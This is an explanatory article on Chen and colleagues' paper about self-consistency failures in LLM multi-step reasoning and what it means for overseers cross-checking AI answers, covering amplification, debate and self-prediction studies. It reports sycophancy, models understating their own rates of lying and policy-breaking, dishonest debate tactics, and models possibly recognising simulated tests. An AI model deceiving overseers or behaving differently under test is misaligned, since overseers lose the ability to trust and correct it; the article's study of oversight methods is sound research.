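# The paper "Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs" and what it means for checking AI answers against one another

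## The paper and the oversight problem it bears on

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested whether large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from large bodies of text to continue or answer a prompt) give answers that are consistent with one another. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 families. When asked to pick their own continuation of a text from a list of five, most of the models chose correctly little or no more often than chance. On problems with several steps, even the two best models got a step right and gave a whole answer consistent with it less than half the time on average.

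These rates matter to an overseer, the person or system that must judge a model's answers. An overseer can redo the sum when a model adds up a restaurant bill, but may have no way to obtain the ground truth (the correct answer) when a model reviews a hundred thousand lines of code or recommends an economic policy. The overseer can still do a cross-check, which requires no ground truth, by asking the model related questions, or asking several models, and seeing whether the answers agree.

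A homeowner who knows nothing about roofs can still check a roofer's prices against one another. Suppose the roofer quotes her £9,000 for the whole job, then a week later quotes separate prices for the tiles, scaffolding and labour that add up to £6,500. Either one of the figures is wrong or the roofer has left something out. The check works because a competent and honest roofer's figures would add up. But a muddled roofer who comes up with a new number each time would fail it just as a dishonest one would, and the homeowner could not tell which she had hired.

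Chen and colleagues measured something close to that muddle in language models. Their paper is about valid reasoning and reliability and never mentions oversight, so any implication for overseers is an inference from its results.

### Where amplification and debate use a cross-check

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on tasks too hard for any person to demonstrate or grade. A human expert receives a hard question and thinks of an easier sub-question that would help, which a copy of the current model answers. After a fixed number of such rounds, the expert combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question, and the model trains to produce that answer directly. As the model improves, the expert and the copies together produce better answers for it to imitate.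 In the paper's example, the task is to choose between two designs for a public transit system. The expert might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, and the question of cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Nobody supplies the right answer at any stage, though the long-term record of real transit systems would provide one after a delay of ten years.

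The training target in this scheme is a cross-check. The model's direct answer to the whole problem has to match an answer that the expert built from the model's own sub-answers. The model's design does not guarantee this match. Christiano and colleagues say that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the expert's breakdown, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole, and that the breakdown serves only to generate training data. If the direct answers stop agreeing with the sub-answers, training has to restore the match.

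Their experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. The program returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path problem, the model gave the first stop on the way from one point to another, and the program returned a question mark if that stop didn't adjoin the starting point. The models learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. That is encouraging, but the program could look up the smallest facts directly in the network and always got them right, so every chain of questions ended in ground truth. A city official weighing transit plans would have much less ground truth to rely on.

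When Christiano and Amodei introduced amplification on OpenAI's website, they compared it with debate, another indirect way for people to supervise work that they cannot do or judge themselves. In a debate, two copies of a model defend rival answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. A team at OpenAI tried the format in late 2019 with human players and physics puzzles, and the dishonest players soon found that they could win by being vague. Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four, by arguing that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first range, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the second, 5 and 7. Each defence holds up by itself, and the judge may not notice that 5 has been counted twice. An opponent can explain this trick in a sentence. Honest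 players often could not do the same in an argument about the water that a melting iceberg displaces, where every phrase had several reasonable readings and they had only a few hundred characters to make their point.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has seen nothing that came later, and may quote the reply to the judge. Here the debater would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy settles on one meaning, the debater knows which part of the argument to attack. If the opponent now defends a different meaning, the judge sees the contradiction. In the formal theory of debate, where the judge is a fast algorithm, cross-examination expands the set of problems that honest play can settle from the class PSPACE (what a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory) to the class NEXP,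 which theorists believe is much larger.

Cross-examination also requires consistency, though. If an honest debater's copies give different replies from the debater's own, the honest side will look like the liar. The theoretical argument also assumes that each debater can predict how the other would answer a given question, because they are copies of each other. This comes close to what Chen and colleagues call hypothetical consistency, which holds when a model's prediction of what it would output matches what it does output. Amplification relies on their other property, compositional consistency, which holds when a model's answer to a problem stays the same after one step is replaced with the model's own answer to that step. The fit is loose in both cases, because amplification and debate would train models for the task, while Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's models without further training.

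### What "self-consistency" means

The general idea is older than the paper. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, defined consistency as invariance, meaning that a model's behaviour should not change when its input is reworded without changing its meaning. They compiled 328 paraphrases of fill-in-the-blank queries, covering 38 kinds of factual relation. All the models they tested had poor consistency, though it varied a lot between relations.

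Chen and colleagues take over this definition and write it in symbols. Let *g*(*p*) be the model's output for a prompt *p*, and let *p* ∼ *q* say that two strings mean the same, in the loose sense that one could stand in for the other without changing the meaning of the whole. A model is self-consistent if, for all prompts *p* and *q*,

*p* ∼ *q* implies *g*(*p*) ∼ *g*(*q*).

In words, if two prompts mean the same thing, so do their outputs. One version of the paper has "if and only if" where the line above has "implies", which is too strict if taken literally. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?" are different questions, but a model that correctly answered "Paris" to both would count as inconsistent. The stricter wording does rule out a model that answers "seven" to everything, which the one-way definition allows. The experiments rely only on the one-way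 definition.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and some rule has to choose among them. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. In principle, the same prompt then always yields the same output. This matters for a test of consistency, because a change in the answer must come from the change in the prompt, not from random sampling.

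Most of the prompts also contained one to ten in-context examples, depending on the task. These are solved examples placed before the question, which give the model a pattern to continue without changing its parameters. The older GPT-3 models needed such a pattern to produce answers in the right form, because they were built to complete text rather than to chat. The number of examples can also affect the results, since a model might fail because it lacks a clear pattern rather than because it is inconsistent.

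The word "self-consistency" has a second meaning in the same literature. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used it to name a method of majority voting, in which the model answers one question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the most common final answer wins. The method needs random sampling, because greedy decoding would make every vote the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still uses the name, reports that 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote can be right even when only 30% of the samples are correct, provided that the wrong answers differ from one another. If they cluster on one mistake, more samples only make that mistake look more reliable.

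Majority voting is a method for picking an answer to one question, whereas self-consistency, as Chen and colleagues use the term, is a property of a model across different questions. A model could give the same answer in 40 samples out of 40 and contradict it when someone rephrased the question, so a lopsided vote is weak evidence that the model would pass a cross-check. From here on, "self-consistency" refers to the property and "majority voting" to the method.

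Researchers have continued to study self-consistency in models newer than GPT-4. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, from 2025, tested models on comparing points on a line and reasoning about a family tree. All the smaller models were highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both strong reasoning models at the time, were not fully consistent. A 2026 position paper, *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, blames the way developers build and test models, one input and one output at a time. Its authors argue that many failures are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses to different inputs. One of their examples is sycophancy, or adapting answers to the user's framing. A single agreeable answer may look fine, but the fault shows when a second user frames the same question the other way and the model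 agrees with that user too.

### Authors, versions and stated conclusion

The paper has seven authors: Angelica Chen, Jason Phang, Alicia Parrish, Vishakh Padmakumar, Chen Zhao, Samuel R. Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho. All list New York University as an affiliation. Parrish also lists Google, and Bowman also lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Chen and colleagues posted the first version in May 2023, with results for GPT-3 models only, and added GPT-4 in revision. The revised experiments use outputs they collected from OpenAI between August 2022 and June 2023. They published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, and the last preprint version dates from 2 February of that year. In the final text, GPT-4 appears in the main results on multi-step problems, but its results on the other test, in which models had to recognise their own continuations, are in an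 appendix.

In a shorter, earlier revision, Chen and colleagues wrote that "larger model size appears to help", but in the final text they wrote only that larger models appear to perform better. The final wording is safer because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it built GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could say whether size or some change in training made the difference. Accordingly, the final text lists new training techniques as well as further scaling among the things that might improve consistency, while the shorter revision listed only scaling. The final text also adds a more pessimistic suggestion, made by Nouha Dziri and colleagues in 2023, that such failures are intrinsic to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models. If Dziri and colleagues were right, neither scale nor training would eliminate the failures altogether. Chen and colleagues did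 not test this suggestion.

Both texts make the same main point, that the results are "an additional reason not to trust the outputs of LLMs" on complex compositional tasks (those whose solution depends on the answers to several steps), especially without extensive empirical validation. Someone deciding whether to let a model do arithmetic can validate it by running a few thousand sums, comparing the results with a calculator's, and counting the errors. An overseer without ground truth cannot do this on the questions that matter most, because validation requires the answers that the overseer lacks. The best available substitute is to validate the model on easier questions with known answers and hope that its record there carries over.

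## Asking a model what it would have answered

Suppose an overseer asks a model to name the best film of 2022, and it answers *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. In a fresh conversation, the overseer asks the model how it would answer that question, and it says *Turning Red*. The model has mispredicted its own answer, regardless of which film is better. Chen and colleagues use this pair of answers to illustrate a failure of hypothetical consistency.

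Their definition extends the one for self-consistency. Let *t* be a template with a gap in it, such as "What would your response to '…' be?", and let *t*(*p*) be the text that results from writing the prompt *p* into the gap. The template counts as hypothetical if *t*(*p*) ∼ *p* for every prompt *p*, meaning that the filled-in template could stand in for the bare prompt. A model is hypothetically consistent if, for every prompt *p* and every hypothetical template *t*,

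*g*(*p*) ∼ *g*(*t*(*p*)).

This means that the model's answer about its output matches the output itself. Any self-consistent model must meet this condition because *p* and *t*(*p*) count as equivalent prompts, but that equivalence is debatable. If a model would wrongly answer 398 to "What is 17 × 24?", then 398 is the right answer to the question about its response, even though the product is 408. A model that calculated correctly when asked about its response, and so answered 408, would count as inconsistent.

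Nobody can try every prompt, so Chen and colleagues measured a rate, the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

### The quilt test

It is hard to check automatically whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing, so the test is multiple choice. One prompt is a Wikipedia passage about a quilt begun in 1856 that carries the autographs of celebrities and politicians. The passage breaks off after the word "Other". Four GPT-3 models, listed here from smallest to largest, continued it in their own ways, and the real article supplied a fifth version:

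- ada-001: "notable quilt authors"
- babbage-001: "famous quilts include"
- curie-001: "signatures include abolitionists"
- davinci-003: "notable figures whose"
- Wikipedia: "figures represented on"

Chen and colleagues shuffled the five continuations, lettered them A to E and put them after a sentence such as "I predict that the next 3 words after [the passage] would be". The model under test had to reply with the letter of its own continuation, so the right choice for davinci-003 was "notable figures whose". Taken literally, the sentence is about how the text continues, so Wikipedia's own words would be the best answer. Only the in-context examples showed that the model should choose its own continuation. Some of the other three templates were clearer, with wording such as "my next 3 words would be".

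The prompts came from 400 Wikipedia articles and from the opening lines of 400 conversations in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues. The articles dated from 30 June 2021 or later, around when the GPT-3 models' training data ended, so those models were unlikely to have memorised them. The number of words to identify ranged from one to six. Chen and colleagues used a prompt only if all five choices were different, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

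| Model | Wikipedia | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001 | about 20% | about 20% |
| davinci-003 | 26–31% | 30–37% |
| GPT-4 | 17.9–27.4% | up to 59.9% |

The three smaller models chose at random, with no preference for their own continuations. davinci-003 did somewhat better than chance, but it did not improve with longer continuations, which contain more clues. GPT-4 did improve with them, and reached its 59.9% on DailyDialog when the continuations were six words long. Chen and colleagues could not explain why GPT-4 did so much better there than the earlier models.

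Some of these correct answers must be lucky guesses. If a model recognises its continuation in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. On that assumption, davinci-003 recognised its continuation about 21% of the time when it achieved its best score of 37%, and GPT-4 did so about 50% of the time when it achieved its best score.

### What the scores can and cannot show

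Chen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on true hypothetical consistency. They would have marked davinci-003 wrong, for example, if it had replied "notable people whose" instead of the letter E, even though that phrase means the same as its original continuation. Such marking lowers the score, but lucky guesses raise it, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

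The content of the test is a bigger problem for an overseer. "Notable figures whose" and "figures represented on" are fragments that contain no claim. If davinci-003 picks the wrong one, it has failed to tell its own style from that of three other models and a Wikipedia editor from a few words, but it has not contradicted itself about the quilt or any other fact. The question about the best film is much closer to something an overseer might ask, but the paper uses it only as an illustration.

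A high score is ambiguous too. The other options in GPT-4's test came from ada-001, babbage-001 and curie-001, all much weaker models. Chen and colleagues left out the two davinci models because their continuations were often identical to GPT-4's. GPT-4 could therefore have scored well by choosing the most fluent option, without any ability to predict its own output. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 scored close to chance on Wikipedia, where the other options came from the same three models.

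Models do seem to use this shortcut in other tests. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on whether they could recognise their own writing. Accuracy was close to perfect when the competing text came from a much weaker model and below chance when it came from a stronger one. When choosing between two texts, the models that most often picked their own as better also tended to identify it as theirs most often. Still, most models did slightly better than chance against rivals of equal strength, so the shortcut does not explain everything. The researchers gave the models no in-context examples, because a model can pass such a test partly by continuing the pattern in the examples.

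Three words may be too little to go on, but longer texts have not always helped. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote texts of about 100 or 500 words and then tried to name the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, when random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts. In one case GPT-5 ruled itself out because, it said, OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between such studies to format, since models do better when they compare two texts side by side than when they judge one alone.

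### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model's ability to predict its own answers would be far more useful to an overseer than its ability to recognise its own prose, which is rarely needed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this ability by asking models about a property of their hypothetical output, such as its second character or whether it would favour the short-term option. They avoided the simpler question "What would your output be?" because a model can get it right by ignoring the question and answering the prompt inside it.

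Before any training on this task, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on up to 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues present this as success in training models to have the hypothetical consistency that Chen and colleagues found lacking.

Better predictions could come from the training examples alone, or from privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. To separate these explanations, Binder and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same record of one model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was right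 about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

The advantage had limits that matter for oversight. Models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, for example whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time. Sycophancy is among the behaviours in the study that an overseer would most want to know about.

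*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises a different objection. Llama might predict its own answers better than GPT-4o can without any access to its own workings, because similar models tend to behave alike and no model is more similar to Llama than itself. A fairer test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared its replies with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

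This weakens the case for privileged access but doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, for example whether a model would still misread code if someone renamed its variables. The training helped considerably, but a second model trained on the same record did just as well. Larger models might still have an advantage, because that comparison used two small models, and Binder and colleagues had found almost no advantage in GPT-3.5, their weakest model.

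Two 2026 studies of newer models seem to conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that models' explanations of their own decisions contain some self-knowledge. Each of 18 models judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar case. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. When the explanations came from a different model that had given the same answer, the reduction was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller.

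This advantage is consistent but small, and between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

In September, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reported much weaker self-knowledge. They measured how nine models from six companies behaved in nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking policy. They then asked each model how often it would behave that way in each situation, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track it at all.

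Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of +0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to +0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. It was +0.28 when they were given the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", and +0.35 when a model's behaviour was compared with what other models predicted about *themselves*. The models could evidently predict something about how AI systems behave, but little about how they differed from one another. The largest models were not detectably better at this, though the study could have missed a small improvement.

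The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Mayne and colleagues had models explain a decision about one case, and the explanation could draw on the same processing that produced the decision. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many cases, and a model doesn't necessarily have a record of that frequency. An overseer who asks "How would you behave if…?" usually wants to know about many cases, and so should expect results more like those of Blandfort and Pawar.

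### Asking the model or running it

These predictions also tend to err in the model's favour. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that an overseer should not be reassured when a model says it would not do something. They suggest asking the model about AI agents in general, or looking at how similar models have behaved. The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor they tried, at +0.53. But neither method would pick out a model that behaves unlike its peers, which is the one an overseer most needs to find. On one of the two tests of policy violations, where models differed a great deal, the average of the others had no predictive value.

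If the overseer wants to know what a copy of the model would say, it is usually better to run the copy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each model's answer with the one it gave when the prompt left out the applicant's race and gender. With no special instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by 3.85 on average, measured in log-odds of yes versus no. When asked to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, the difference more than doubled, to 9.24. The models did better when they could see the answer of a fresh copy that had received only the redacted prompt, and they mostly deferred to it. Cross-examination in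 debate has the same advantage, because the debater questions an actual copy of the opponent.

Training can make self-descriptions far more accurate, at least in a narrow area. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when its stated rules for refusing requests matched what it then did. A separate auditor model that read those rules predicted refusals correctly 36% of the time before the training and 92% of the time after it. But training can also change the behaviour the model is supposed to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own conduct, the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. An overseer would have to measure the behaviour again after training to know whether the description was still accurate.

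An overseer can test a model's loan decisions and refusals, because such tests take little effort and harm nobody. It is much harder to find out what a model would do with control of a power grid, because the overseer can't safely give it that control. A simulated grid might not show what it would do either, if the model recognised the simulation. Self-prediction would be most valuable in such cases, but the overseer would have no measured behaviour to compare it with.

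## Replacing a step with the model's own answer

In their other test, Chen and colleagues replaced one step of a problem with the model's own answer to that step and checked whether the final answer changed. Suppose a model gives *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film of 2022. If it gives the length of the best film of 2022 as 2 hours 19 minutes, it should give the same length when the question names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* instead.

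In symbols, *p* is now one step of a problem and *t* is the rest of the problem, with a gap where the step belongs, so the whole problem is *t*(*p*). The model's sub-answer is *g*(*p*), its direct answer is *g*(*t*(*p*)), and its substituted answer is *g*(*t*(*g*(*p*))). Compositional consistency requires the last two to match:

*g*(*t*(*p*)) ∼ *g*(*t*(*g*(*p*))).

The paper's worked example is (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). The model gets three separate prompts, one for 2 × 3, one for 6 / 2 and one for the whole expression. Chen and colleagues then put each of the first two answers into the expression separately. If those answers are 6 and 3, the new prompts are 6 + (6 / 2) and (2 × 3) + 3. They compare the model's answer to each new prompt with its answer to the whole expression. If the model answered 9 to the whole expression, 9 to the first new prompt and 10 to the second, it would pass the first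 comparison and fail the second.

### Sums and database queries

Chen and colleagues generated 400 arithmetic expressions at random. The expressions used the four basic operations on whole numbers from 1 to 999, with brackets nested up to five deep. Each prompt contained three to ten in-context examples, and the model had to answer without writing out any working.

The second task used 400 questions from GeoQuery, a set of US geography questions with translations into FunQL, a database query language. For example, "Which state has the city with the most population?" becomes `state(loc_1(largest_one(population_1(city(all)))))`. One step is to translate the phrase "city with the most population". Putting the model's translation of that phrase back into the question would have produced a mixture of English and code, so Chen and colleagues used a looser criterion. They counted a case as consistent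 if the model translated the phrase correctly and the same code appeared in its translation of the whole question, even if the rest of that translation was wrong. The GeoQuery rate is therefore an upper bound on the true consistency rate.

"Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs" tests six models but lists only five by name: ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001, davinci-003 and GPT-4. The sixth seems to be davinci-001, an older version of davinci-003 that appears in a plot of the arithmetic results. davinci-003 and GPT-4 did best, but both were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% on GeoQuery. GPT-4 was much more consistent than davinci-003 on arithmetic. More in-context examples raised every model's consistency on GeoQuery, so some of the failures there may have come from unfamiliarity with FunQL.

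In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model got the step right but its two final answers differed. On GeoQuery, about 41% of the inconsistencies came from a wrong sub-answer. In the other 59%, the model translated the phrase correctly by itself but translated it differently in the full query. For example, a model might translate "Texas" as `stateid('texas')` but write `state(name("texas"))` when translating a question about the state's population.

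### What counts as consistent

The paper's formal definition is stricter than the equation above, because it also asks whether the sub-answer is correct. That makes four cases, which the sum (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) can illustrate:

| Sub-answer for 2 × 3 | Direct answer | Substituted answer | Chen and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (right) | 9 | 9 | consistent |
| 6 (right) | 10 | 9 | inconsistent |
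| 5 (wrong) | 8 | 8 | inconsistent |
| 5 (wrong) | 9 | 8 | not counted |

The third row is odd. A model that answers 5 for 2 × 3 should answer 8 for the whole sum, and this one does. Its answers are wrong, but most people would call them consistent. In the fourth row, the wrong sub-answer has turned the sum into a different problem, 5 + (6 / 2). Chen and colleagues leave such cases out because there is no reason to expect two different problems to have the same answer.

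Applying these labels requires knowing that 2 × 3 is 6. An overseer without ground truth sees only whether the direct and substituted answers match, and so can't tell the first row from the third or the second from the fourth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 100 cases a model is consistent in 45, gives mismatched final answers after a correct sub-answer in 45, gives matching final answers after a wrong sub-answer in 5, and falls into the uncounted category in 5. The published rate would be 45 out of 95, or 47%, while the overseer would see 50 matches and 50 mismatches. In this example, the sub-answer is right in 45 of the 50 matches and 45 of the 50 mismatches, so the overseer learns nothing from the comparison about whether the model got the step right.

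The paper is unclear about the denominator. The definition excludes the fourth case, which gives 45 out of 95. But the description of the arithmetic task defines the rate as how often the sub-answer is correct and the final answers match, which could mean 45 out of 100. The choice matters little here but could matter a lot for a weak model that gets many steps wrong.

On arithmetic, models that were right more often were also consistent more often, and the relationship was roughly linear. Chen and colleagues infer that training models to be correct helps make them consistent. That may be true, but some of the relationship follows from the paper's definition of consistency, since a case can count as consistent only if the sub-answer is correct, and two correct final answers to the same sum always match.

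### Which answer to trust

In arithmetic, a mismatch proves that the model has made a mistake. If the sub-answer is right, the original and substituted prompts have the same correct answer, so two different final answers cannot both be right. If the sub-answer is wrong, the model has already made a mistake there. The overseer therefore knows that at least one of the three answers is wrong, but not which one.

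This is awkward for amplification, where training settles every mismatch in favour of the sub-answers. That would correct a direct answer of 10 to 9 in the second row of the table, but replace a correct 9 with an incorrect 8 in the fourth. The overseer can't tell these cases apart without doing the multiplication.

The paper's 90% figure leaves out the fourth row, where the sub-answer is wrong and the final answers differ, so it doesn't show how often a mismatch comes with a wrong sub-answer. It therefore doesn't establish that the sub-answers are usually the ones to trust. Even when the sub-answer is correct, the substituted answer can be wrong, because the model still has to do the rest of the sum.

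### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

The overseer's version of the test doesn't check whether the sub-answer is right, but it could still be useful if models that give consistent answers tend to be accurate. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested this on two-step questions. One was which harbour contains the island where *Ninja Warrior* was filmed in Australia. The model answered the whole question directly. It then answered the first step (Cockatoo Island) and, with that answer filled in, the second (Sydney Harbour). Bottman and colleagues scored how closely the direct answer agreed with the step-by-step one.

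Bottman and colleagues tested twelve standard models, which do not reason at length before they answer, on four sets of 403 to 625 questions each. They told the models not to explain their reasoning, which kept the format close to that of the original test. In every set, the models that were consistent more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. They also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much those answers agreed. That measure correlated with accuracy about as strongly on two of the sets (0.93 and 0.87) but much more weakly on the other two (0.43 and 0.46).

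These correlations can help estimate a new model's accuracy. When Bottman and colleagues fitted a line to eleven of the models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth, their predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. However, fitting the line required correct answers to the same questions, which an overseer may not have.

Agreement can also help an overseer judge whether a particular answer is right. Across about 24,600 model-question pairs, it predicted correctness even after Bottman and colleagues accounted for how much the model's answers varied between samples. An overseer who can check both agreement and variation therefore has reason to do so.

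But when the direct and step-by-step answers disagreed, either one could be right, so always trusting the steps would sometimes fail. One question was which mythology is associated with the city where the sculptor Eutychides was born. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology" when given the whole question at once. Step by step, it correctly named the city, Sicyon, but the next question was only what Sicyon is part of, and it answered with the region, Corinthia. Another question was who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. When asked directly, Cogito v2.1, a reasoning model, answered Clark Gable, her co-star. Step by step, it identified Vivien Leigh and then named both her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the expected answer.

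Cogito was one of five reasoning models in the study. These models had no steps written out in advance, so another model extracted the steps from each model's reasoning. When each method used three calls to the model, repeated sampling predicted correctness better than comparing direct and step-by-step answers, but combining the two methods worked better than sampling alone. The comparison made no statistically significant contribution on one of the four sets of questions.

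The evidence has other limits. Every problem had only two steps, and for the standard models human annotators had already identified them. Someone overseeing a model that plans a transit system would have to identify the steps first, and a badly worded step could produce a false alarm, as happened with Sicyon. The study also left out the largest commercial models of its time, such as GPT-5. Sometimes a model's answers matched each other but were wrong, which no comparison of this kind can detect.

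### Larger models and written reasoning

Chen and colleagues' models had to answer immediately, much like a person working out a sum with three-digit numbers and five layers of brackets in their head, which few people could do. Today's models usually write out their reasoning first. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from this, so a test of immediate answers misses most of the improvement.

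Immediate answers have improved as well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% right, and 60% when meaningless filler text was added after the question. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. These figures measure correctness, so they don't show how often the models contradicted themselves.

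*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) came closer to the original test, using the same question-and-answer format with tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author. It measured how often a model that got both steps right still got the whole question wrong. In every such failure, the model gives the right answer when its own answer to the first step is substituted into the question.

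| Models compared | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning model) | 49% → 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 41% → 31% |

Larger models did better up to a point, but Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models did better than standard models of the same generation, though OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o4-mini to show that reasoning was the cause. Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a small Llama model for traces of the intermediate answer. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign that it had identified the director first. If a model can reach an answer without the intermediate steps, there is no particular reason to expect its direct and substituted answers to match.

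The way a model learns to reason may matter too. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct final answers, with models that had learned to imitate its written reasoning. The models knew the relevant facts equally well but differed by 47 points in how well they combined them. This is a correlation, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

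Written reasoning does not remove the problem. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six models 354 mathematics problems and plenty of room to write out their work. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every step tested but not the whole problem, even when given a list of those steps with the correct answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because Wang and colleagues picked problems that a small model failed despite being able to solve the steps. They also didn't test the final step separately, so it may have been too hard in some cases.

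Other kinds of consistency are similarly uneven. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked 350 logic questions in five versions each, for example by adding a double negative. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right, but GPT-5.4 got all five versions right only 86.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini only 60.3%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 85.4% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 got much better at nested negatives, but it now often replied "Cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some" that did have an answer. o4-mini, an older reasoning model, scored 96.9%.

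Reasoning models were not always more consistent than other models. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* had models judge which of two items came earlier, for every pair in a set of 20. It then estimated the share of judgements that did not fit a single order, which requires no ground truth. On the ancient history set, the share was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 14.7% for o4-mini, and 13.7% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

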